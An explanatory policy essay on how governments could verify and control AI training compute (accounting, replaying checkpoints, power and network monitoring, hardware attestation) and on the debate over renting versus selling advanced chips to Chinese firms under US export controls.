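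Sceptics reply that the evidence isn't good enough yet, or that collecting it would expose too much. Scher and Thiergart favour checking the computation but accept much of this. They expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of development. Some of the most informative ones require access to a developer's code, which a government might one day guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They also point out that access can make up for missing technology, since inspectors could start reading code immediately if companies let them.

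### Adding up a data centre's work

In compute accounting, a verifier adds up the compute used by the declared jobs it has confirmed, compares the total with what the chips could have done, and checks whether the difference could hide a violation. The accounting has to cover every chip in the building, because a hidden run could be on any of them.

Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The total is

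989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 100,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would be about 3% of that. If the verifier's total could be off by more than 3%, the run could fall within the margin of error.

| Hidden run | Share of the operations performed | Share of the chips' peak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.3% | 0.13% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% | 1.3% |
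| 10²⁶ FLOP | 33% | 13% |

Recomputation alone can cause a much larger error than 3%. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. An extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations could also come from another job. If all the chips in the building were training models and repeated every forward pass once, a quarter of their operations would be repeats. That is 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to hide seven runs of 10²⁵. To reduce the error, the verifier would have to find out how each job used its memory, which usually means looking at the code.

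Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose three ways to do the accounting. The simplest is to count chip-hours and assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

The operator of the example data centre must account for 216 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation but an honest operator achieved 40%, the declared work accounts for only 173 million of them, and the operator comes under suspicion for the other 43 million. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator achieved more, the declared work took fewer hours than the verifier calculates, and the operator could use the difference for undeclared work without being noticed. Ruling out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require knowing the utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points.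 Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware.

Their other two options rely on physical measurements. The verifier could estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use and cap the amount of recomputation. Or it could check that the power use or network traffic in each chip-hour matches the pattern the declared job should produce. All three options also need a way to confirm that the declared jobs took place.

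### Re-running part of the work

During training, a developer normally saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. If it also keeps the data, settings and random numbers it used, a verifier can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and see whether the result matches. The verifier picks the intervals at random after the developer has handed over its record.

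Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 5% of them. Re-running 60 gives the verifier a 95% chance of catching at least one false interval, using 0.6% of the original compute. For a large run, even that small share is a lot of compute. If the run took 10²⁶ operations, the verifier would need about 600 H100s for a month, in a data centre secure enough for the developer to trust with its weights and code. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the remaining tasks.

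Recent tests are encouraging but small. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays. In tests on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method added little work for the trainer. These models are much smaller than BLOOM, let alone today's frontier models. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop, and nothing published since suggests otherwise.

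A replay may not exactly match the original run even if the developer is honest, because the results of large training runs depend on the particular chips and on some randomness in how they calculate. The verifier therefore has to allow a margin of error, and widening it fails fewer honest developers but gives dishonest ones more room to cheat. Random checks can also miss a fault confined to a few points in the run, so Baker and colleagues want to add lightweight tests on every interval.

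A bigger problem for accounting is that a real job may have needed less computing than recorded. The overstated hours would then conceal other work. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the code for unnecessary operations, but they consider this one of the harder checks to get right.

### Reading power and network traffic

Workload classification is less intrusive because it tries to recognise training without seeing the code. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds new to the software. It mistook other work for training about 3% of the time.

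These readings pass through software that the chips' operator may control. An auditor can avoid this by attaching its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways, each of which reduced its speed by 28 to 69%. A detector developed without examples of the disguise it was tested on caught at least 99% of training disguised in three of these ways and 48 to 88% in the fourth. An additional rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

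A detector can also learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a test of this approach on 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need a stricter threshold or a way to combine the signals.

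The method also depends on an honest reference recording. If the operator trains a model while the auditor is recording "permitted" work, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that an inspector read the code while making the recording and rely on the sensors afterwards.

A meter on a building's power supply would be much simpler to install than a probe on every chip, and it might detect the rhythm of large training runs. About once a second, the chips calculate together, drawing a lot of power, then exchange results and draw less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The strongest disguise they found let 13% of runs escape a full day of monitoring, but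 in small experiments it required 93% more compute to train an equally good model. All the power readings were simulated because the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. Equipment that smooths a building's power demand could also weaken the signal, and a company may install it for ordinary reasons.

The rhythm shows that something like training is happening, but not how large the run is. At a site that may lawfully train small models, the meter would respond to those as well. Total energy use seems a more promising measure of size, since every operation uses some. At any moment,

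power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

A power meter measures only the energy a machine uses, and the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much this matters on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A specific schedule they tried could hide at least 41%. The upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% under the most restrictive extra conditions, such as letting the verifier re-run the declared work under known settings.

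A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations is only 1.3% of the example data centre's peak capacity. Even if the best A100 figure applied to the centre's H100s, power metering could miss 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. It might rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶, but only if the verifier already had much more than a power reading. Power data can therefore help show that a site is training when it claims not to be, but it can't settle a dispute over how many operations the site performed.

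A verifier can also use network traffic as evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped hash, a short code calculated from the data, for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The verifier doesn't need to read the traffic to record the hashes. If a question arises later, the operator has to show that its declared jobs account for the recorded traffic.

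Another option is to limit the traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. Chatbot text needs little bandwidth, but a large training run has to exchange far more data. At 40% utilisation, one group of 128 H100s could perform only about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, or 4% of 10²⁵. Inspectors could check the cabling and monitor it by camera without seeing any code. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this would be feasible within a year.

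But the limits might obstruct permitted work with images and video, and they become less useful as more developers learn to train over slow connections, as INTELLECT-1's developers did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods grow more similar.

### Reports signed by the hardware

A chip that can sign a statement about its identity could also sign statements about the computation it runs, such as which program it loaded or the hash of the weights in its memory at a given time. A verifier could compare these with the developer's checkpoints. This would make re-running the computation a much stronger check, because the record the developer submits would have to be consistent with what the chips logged at the time.

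A signature shows that nobody has altered a statement since the chip produced it, but not that the chip measured correctly. Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can also sign false statements that appear to come from the chip. Nvidia already sells chips with "confidential computing", which protects data and programs while they are in use. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-funded state. A government might also distrust a chip from a rival country's manufacturer, even if it appeared secure.

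The researchers instead propose putting a separate secure processor next to each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. Both sides could examine the processor's design, and companies could fit it to chips they already own. The researchers estimated in 2024 that this would take two to five years. Kimpson and colleagues write that the tamper-resistant connections and signed monitoring software needed for trustworthy chip readings still don't exist.

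Software can already produce simpler signed records of training. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a developer submits a job to a platform, which runs it and signs a record of the data, settings and finished model. The prototype handles only small classification and regression models for tables and images. More importantly, a regulator relying on the record would have to trust whoever controls the platform. That could work if a neutral body ran the platform, but not if a company ran it to report on its own data centre.

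### Several layers of checks

Since no method is reliable alone, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six. They focus on agreements between states about uses of thousands of chips for months at a time. The checks must establish that declared work is as described, that known data centres are doing no large undeclared work, and that no data centres are hidden.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main difficulty |
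|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed logs of the chips' activity | Chips may be insecure or come from a supplier one side distrusts |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared jobs | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An independent estimate of how much the chips were used | Converting measurements into operations |
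| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff of violations or false declarations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information about undeclared sites and work | Other countries can't easily verify it |

The argument for layers is that a cheat has to defeat all of them. If three independent layers each caught half of all violations, together they would miss one in eight. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but network taps and sensors would probably both send their data to a trusted cluster for analysis, so anyone who compromised the cluster could defeat both.

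Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin soon, because they need no new technology and large AI projects employ hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that the technical layers could probably be circumvented until research had progressed substantially. The 2026 experiments made progress, particularly in detecting training from power use. But one of them, the A100 study that Baker co-wrote, found that a power meter places only a loose limit on hidden work. Baker's layered scheme already combined sensors with re-running, and this finding suggests that the combination is necessary.

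### When the chips are rented

Renting makes it harder to account for all the computation. Suppose company A owns the example data centre and, as before, leases 30,000 chips to B, which sublets 10,000 of them to C. At 40% utilisation, the leased chips perform 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Even if A explains every operation on its other 70,000 chips, the unexplained computation is still nine times the size of the run the verifier wants to rule out.

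A may be unable to explain it. Bare-metal tenants run their own software, and confidential computing is designed to keep the host from reading a tenant's work. A can supply the chip-hours and power readings, but only B and C have the checkpoints and code needed for a re-run. Their leases would have to require them to cooperate. They would reasonably want to send these to a neutral verifier, since a landlord may also be a competitor.

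*OVIG* (2026) describes a related arrangement in which a model's owner hires a provider to train it. The owner first publishes the task and an acceptable margin of error. The provider trains the model and commits to a record of the run before learning which randomly chosen parts a committee will replay. It gets paid if all of them pass. In an ordinary lease the tenant does the training, so the tenant would have to make the commitment. A lease could require a deposit that the tenant would lose if the replay failed.

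Renting can also make checking easier, because the cloud provider could report on how its chips are used. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying machine, so the provider can collect the chips' readings without trusting the customer. An owner training on its own chips could falsify those readings unless the hardware prevented it. The provider is still not a fully reliable source, since it may not want to lose a large customer.

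The provider's readings matter most when a developer splits a training run across providers, because the parts can be added up correctly only if each provider recognises its own part as training. Suppose five providers each have a 43% chance of recognising a disguised part, the lowest of Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures for the hardest jobs. There is a 94% chance that at least one notices, but only a 1.5% chance that all five do. At 87% accuracy, all five would notice about half the time. The providers are therefore much more likely to raise a suspicion than to get the right total. If they all use the same software, a disguise that fools one will probably fool the others, so the 94% figure is too high.

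Computation is harder to check on shared machines because a meter on a server or building measures all the tenants together and can't show which one caused a rise in power. Readings from individual chips help if each tenant has whole chips, but if several tenants take turns on one chip, the verifier has to rely on the provider's allocation log. Reference recordings also go out of date when a new tenant arrives, and an inspector can't review new code every hour at a site that rents by the hour.

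Finally, lending allows two companies to use the same evidence. Suppose B carries out a training run of 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations on its leased chips and keeps perfect records. B submits the records to account for its lease, and A submits a copy to account for work on its own 70,000 chips, some of which it used for an undeclared run of the same size. The verifier re-runs parts of both submissions, and both pass because the training really happened. The declared operations also add up to the expected 3.1 × 10²⁶. The verifier has counted B's run twice, and the second entry hides A's undeclared run.

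To prevent this, the evidence has to show which chips did the work and when. Each training record could list serial numbers and hours and refer to the matching lease record, and the chips could sign the record with their own keys. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier supply a value during the job that affects its later results, which would prove that they didn't exist beforehand. Timestamped traffic records would help tie the job to one data centre. The verifier could then reject any submission that claims chip-hours already attributed to another job, and look for near-copies with altered details.

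The record of a run spread over two sites should also list the chips and hours at both sites but give the total for the model only once. If the sites are in different countries, each may have its own verifier, and neither would notice that the other had accepted the same record. To catch this, the verifiers would have to compare chip-hours, perhaps through encrypted matching.

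## Is rented compute easier to govern than sold compute?

A cloud provider that can't tell what a customer is computing can still switch off the customer's machines. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS, argue that this makes renting easier to control than selling. They thought it premature to ban all renting to Chinese companies, and wanted the US government to treat rental as a channel it could watch and close if necessary. Their comparison covers four kinds of control:

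| What a government may want to control | Sold chips | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only | Where customers are, if the provider checks |
| User | First buyer only | Each customer, if identity checks continue |
| Use | Nothing after the sale | How much compute each customer uses |
| Later changes | Nothing after the sale | The provider can restrict or stop access at any time |

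Control over use is weaker than the table suggests. Heim and Egan acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, so in practice a provider would limit the amount of compute instead. That limit is not enough to apply BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, which exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops, according to The Vanguard USA. A tenant with 1,000 H100s could claim to be running a recommender system while training a language model, and the provider would bill it the same amount for either use.

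Under one proposed scheme, a provider would get warnings as a customer approached a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example at 50% and 80%. At the threshold, the provider would verify the customer's identity, or end access if it couldn't. Companies on the Entity List, which need a licence to receive controlled American goods, could not go above the threshold. Chinese companies not on the list could do so until the government found that models of that size were dangerous enough to justify a wider cut-off.

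Others have since proposed renting chips instead of selling them. When Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China, a CNAS commentary (2025) argued that the United States should rent chips to China to keep its lead in hardware. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* recommends renting out chips in American data centres for similar reasons.

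The case for renting is much stronger for chips in Texas than for chips in Malaysia. A Malaysian data centre's operator has to buy the chips before renting them out, so the US government has only a seller's weak control over the operator, and only the operator has a landlord's strong control over the tenant. Yet most of the known renting by Chinese companies is in Southeast Asia. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent there because Washington can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States.

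### Who can switch off the machines?

After SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote that his company would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

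The statement supports Heim and Egan on one point, which is that SpaceX can take capacity back from its tenant, whereas Nvidia can't take back the chips it sold for the site. But the person claiming this control is a private landlord who also owns a competing AI developer. He made the claim in a social media post, which isn't a contract term, and SpaceX may not need such a term because either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice.

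Reclaiming the site would also do less than the statement implies. Anthropic would still have Claude's weights and could run them on chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though it would have less capacity for customers. All the large providers would have to act together to stop a dangerous model, and they would probably do so only under a government order. A government that relied on providers would also need a way to stop them from using safety as a pretext for hurting a rival.

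### "You can't buy it"

Many American lawmakers see rental as a loophole in the export controls. Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) covers the House debate of 12 January on the bill to let BIS license remote access. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Another supporter, Michael Baumgartner, worried that foreign users would rent American chips for surveillance, cyberattacks and AI models that help build weapons of mass destruction.

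These lawmakers have a good reason to distrust a later cut-off, because a provider can take back capacity but can't undo the work its chips have already done. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for a 90-day training run at 40% utilisation, which comes to 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A cut-off after day 90 has no effect on the model, because training is complete. If the provider cuts the customer off on day 60, the customer still keeps a partly trained model and can finish training it elsewhere. That model has already used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

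Selling the chips would still have been worse, because the customer could have repeated the training run about sixteen times over four years and nobody could have stopped it remotely. A compute provider that reacts too late to prevent the first model can still prevent the next fifteen. Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous the first model is.

The two camps also agree on more than their slogans suggest. Heim and Egan would bar companies on the Entity List from large-scale rental. A bill that John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer announced in June 2026 would have American cloud companies verify their users and would protect them legally when they report misuse, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer described the problem as adversaries "renting what they can't buy", but Heim and Egan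 also asked for identity checks. The main disagreement is over whether Chinese companies on no blacklist should have access until someone finds a reason to stop them, or only after someone approves it.

Blocking compute rentals wouldn't make chip sales easier to control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies, but also finds that the licence terms for H200s sold to China are difficult to audit and enforce.

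### Is counting worth the cost?

Some critics doubt that governments should count compute this precisely, whether it is rented or sold. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made much of this case in its comments on the Diffusion Rule. Its members account for more than 99% of US chip industry revenue and stood to lose sales under the rule's quotas. It therefore had an obvious interest in criticising the rule, but some of its objections are valid.

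One of them is double counting. Unfinished chips often pass through several countries during manufacture, and another BIS rule would have counted them against each country's quota. In the association's hypothetical example, chips with a total of 0.9 million TPP use up 2.7 million TPP of quota across all the countries. The association also expected companies to apply early and for more than they needed, partly to block competitors. BIS could have fixed the double counting by using only the quota of the country where the finished chips would be installed. The rush for licences would have been harder to prevent, since early applicants have an advantage under any quota.

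Thresholds also become outdated as chips and algorithms improve. Faster chips are a reason to raise the limit. Semiconductor Industry Association members reported that the TPP of some products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. It takes 758 H100s to exceed BIS's limit for remote access, but it would take only 190 chips that were four times as fast, so a larger number of ordinary customers would need checking. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit, because they let developers do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026.

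In a 2025 letter described in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, Moolenaar proposed keeping exported chips just ahead of the best chip China could make in quantity. The threshold would stay current, but officials would have to know what China can make. He expected 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, using Epoch AI's data, later put China's supply of the 910B and the newer 910C since early 2024 at 1.25 million. The figures don't cover the same period or models, but the letter's estimate looks far too low.

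TPP can also be a misleading measure of hardware. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the chips are slow at arithmetic. But each H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. A count meant to limit training can therefore seriously understate how many users a company could serve.

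The cost of checking customers depends mostly on where the threshold is set. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that compliance with financial-crime rules cost firms in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022. They expect compute checks to cost far less because very few customers would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, since a training run of that size cost at least $350 million at 2023 prices. At the $5 per chip-hour they assumed, a customer with 758 H100s pays about $2.7 million a month. If a thorough ownership check cost $20,000, it would be less than 1% of that customer's monthly bill, but over two-thirds of the monthly bill for a customer renting a single eight-chip server.

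These objections are good reasons to keep thresholds high and review them often, but less convincing as reasons not to count at all, because export controls limit hardware whether or not anyone knows how well the controls are working. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. Without that figure, neither side can easily show that it is right about rental.

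Even with better counting, the answer would still depend on whether officials would cut off a customer in time, how much a developer can do with compute below the thresholds, and how soon it could find another supplier.

### Would a cut-off come in time?

The record so far is discouraging because officials have acted slowly. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, in 2024. By June 2025 Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list, and a criminal investigation began the same year, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The rule on remote access did not follow until November 2026, and a developer could train several models in two years. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The case concerns suspected diversion of chips as well as renting, so it is only indirect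 evidence of how fast officials would act against a customer renting compute.

Officials had political reasons to wait. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting late on Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. That risk was real, because China had responded to an expansion of US export controls in 2025 with broad restrictions on rare earths. China also said it would take necessary measures in response to the remote-access rule.

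According to Tan, the United States can use a cut-off only once, which is another reason to save it. American agencies may also learn about Chinese developers from their use of American clouds, and would lose that information if the developers left. Operators that rent out compute also have reason to delay, because Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, and an operator that ended such a contract early would lose most of the income it expected.

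Heim and Egan's plan also assumed that American developers would build the most advanced models first and report their safety tests to the government. With that early warning, the government could restrict rental before Chinese developers caught up. The reporting requirement ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

The lawmakers have the better evidence on this point. A cut-off that requires a cabinet decision during trade talks will probably come late. Writing the cut-off into the lease could reduce the delay, because access would stop automatically when an unverified customer reached a set number of chip-hours. An operator could still ignore the clause, but nobody would have to decide during a crisis whether to use it.

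### How much can a developer do below the thresholds?

Tan gives two examples of rental at different scales. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan calls enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. Tencent, a much larger company, agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion.

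Even the smaller cluster, INF Tech's, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two months at 40% utilisation if its chips were B200s, each with about 2.3 times the capacity of an H100. At that rate it would need a year and a half to reach 10²⁶, while Tencent's cluster could do so in under three months. Both clusters are also well above BIS's limit, so new rentals of this kind would need a licence.

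Renting below BIS's limit may help Chinese companies mainly indirectly. Heim and Egan warned that they could rent chips abroad for small tasks and keep their own for training. Suppose a company in China uses 10,000 H100-equivalents to run its chatbot. It could move the chatbot to fourteen unlinked foreign sites with 700 H100s each, just below the limit, and train a new model on the chips freed at home. Splitting a chatbot between sites is much easier than splitting a training run, because separate copies of a model don't need to exchange updates. The foreign operators wouldn't see any training, because it would all happen in China.

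Sceptics might argue that compute can't matter very much, because Chinese developers do well with little hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Yet their models trailed the leading American ones by only about seven months on average, according to another Epoch AI estimate in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026).

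But the 5% figure counts chips by owner. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14% of Epoch AI's world total, and that it rents about 1.03 million of them (range 0.6 to 1.8 million). Although these ranges are wide, counting rented chips under their owners clearly makes Chinese developers look more efficient than they are. Some of these developers also trained on answers from Claude, which adds capability without appearing in their compute totals. The seven-month gap is therefore weak evidence of how much anyone can achieve with compute alone.

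ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over such a long distance causes delays. This seems wrong for a run that stays inside one data centre. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance increasingly train their most advanced models in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*.

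### How fast could substitutes arrive?

Chip companies have long warned that strict rules would drive customers to other suppliers. Nvidia complained that country quotas would end up "pushing the world to alternative technologies", as quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*. Nvidia was defending its own sales, and nobody can check the prediction because BIS never enforced the quotas. Continued sales also wouldn't necessarily keep customers loyal. Just Security accepts that Nvidia's software and networking make its chips hard to replace, but concludes that selling them to China is unlikely to create lasting dependence.

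Chinese companies' behavior under the older controls is more informative, since many rented Nvidia chips abroad instead of relying on Chinese ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), says Chinese developers still tell him they prefer Nvidia. He adds that Chinese chipmakers haven't been able to meet demand, though this could start to change in 2027.

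ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chipmakers have supplied AI compute equal to about 900,000 H100s in total, slightly less than its central estimate of what China rents. To replace the rented chips, they would have to supply more compute than they have so far, and outsiders don't know whether Chinese chips perform as advertised. Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese chips for export, which would make it even harder for data centres in Southeast Asia to switch to them in the near term.

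A strict rule would therefore probably reduce the compute available to Chinese developers for a year or two, but it would also help Chinese chipmakers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that US controls slow Chinese AI companies but leave Chinese chipmakers with "the whole Chinese market". A government that keeps rental open so that it can cut off access in an emergency delays the benefit to chipmakers. But if Triolo is right about 2027, a tenant it cuts off a few years from now may move to Huawei.
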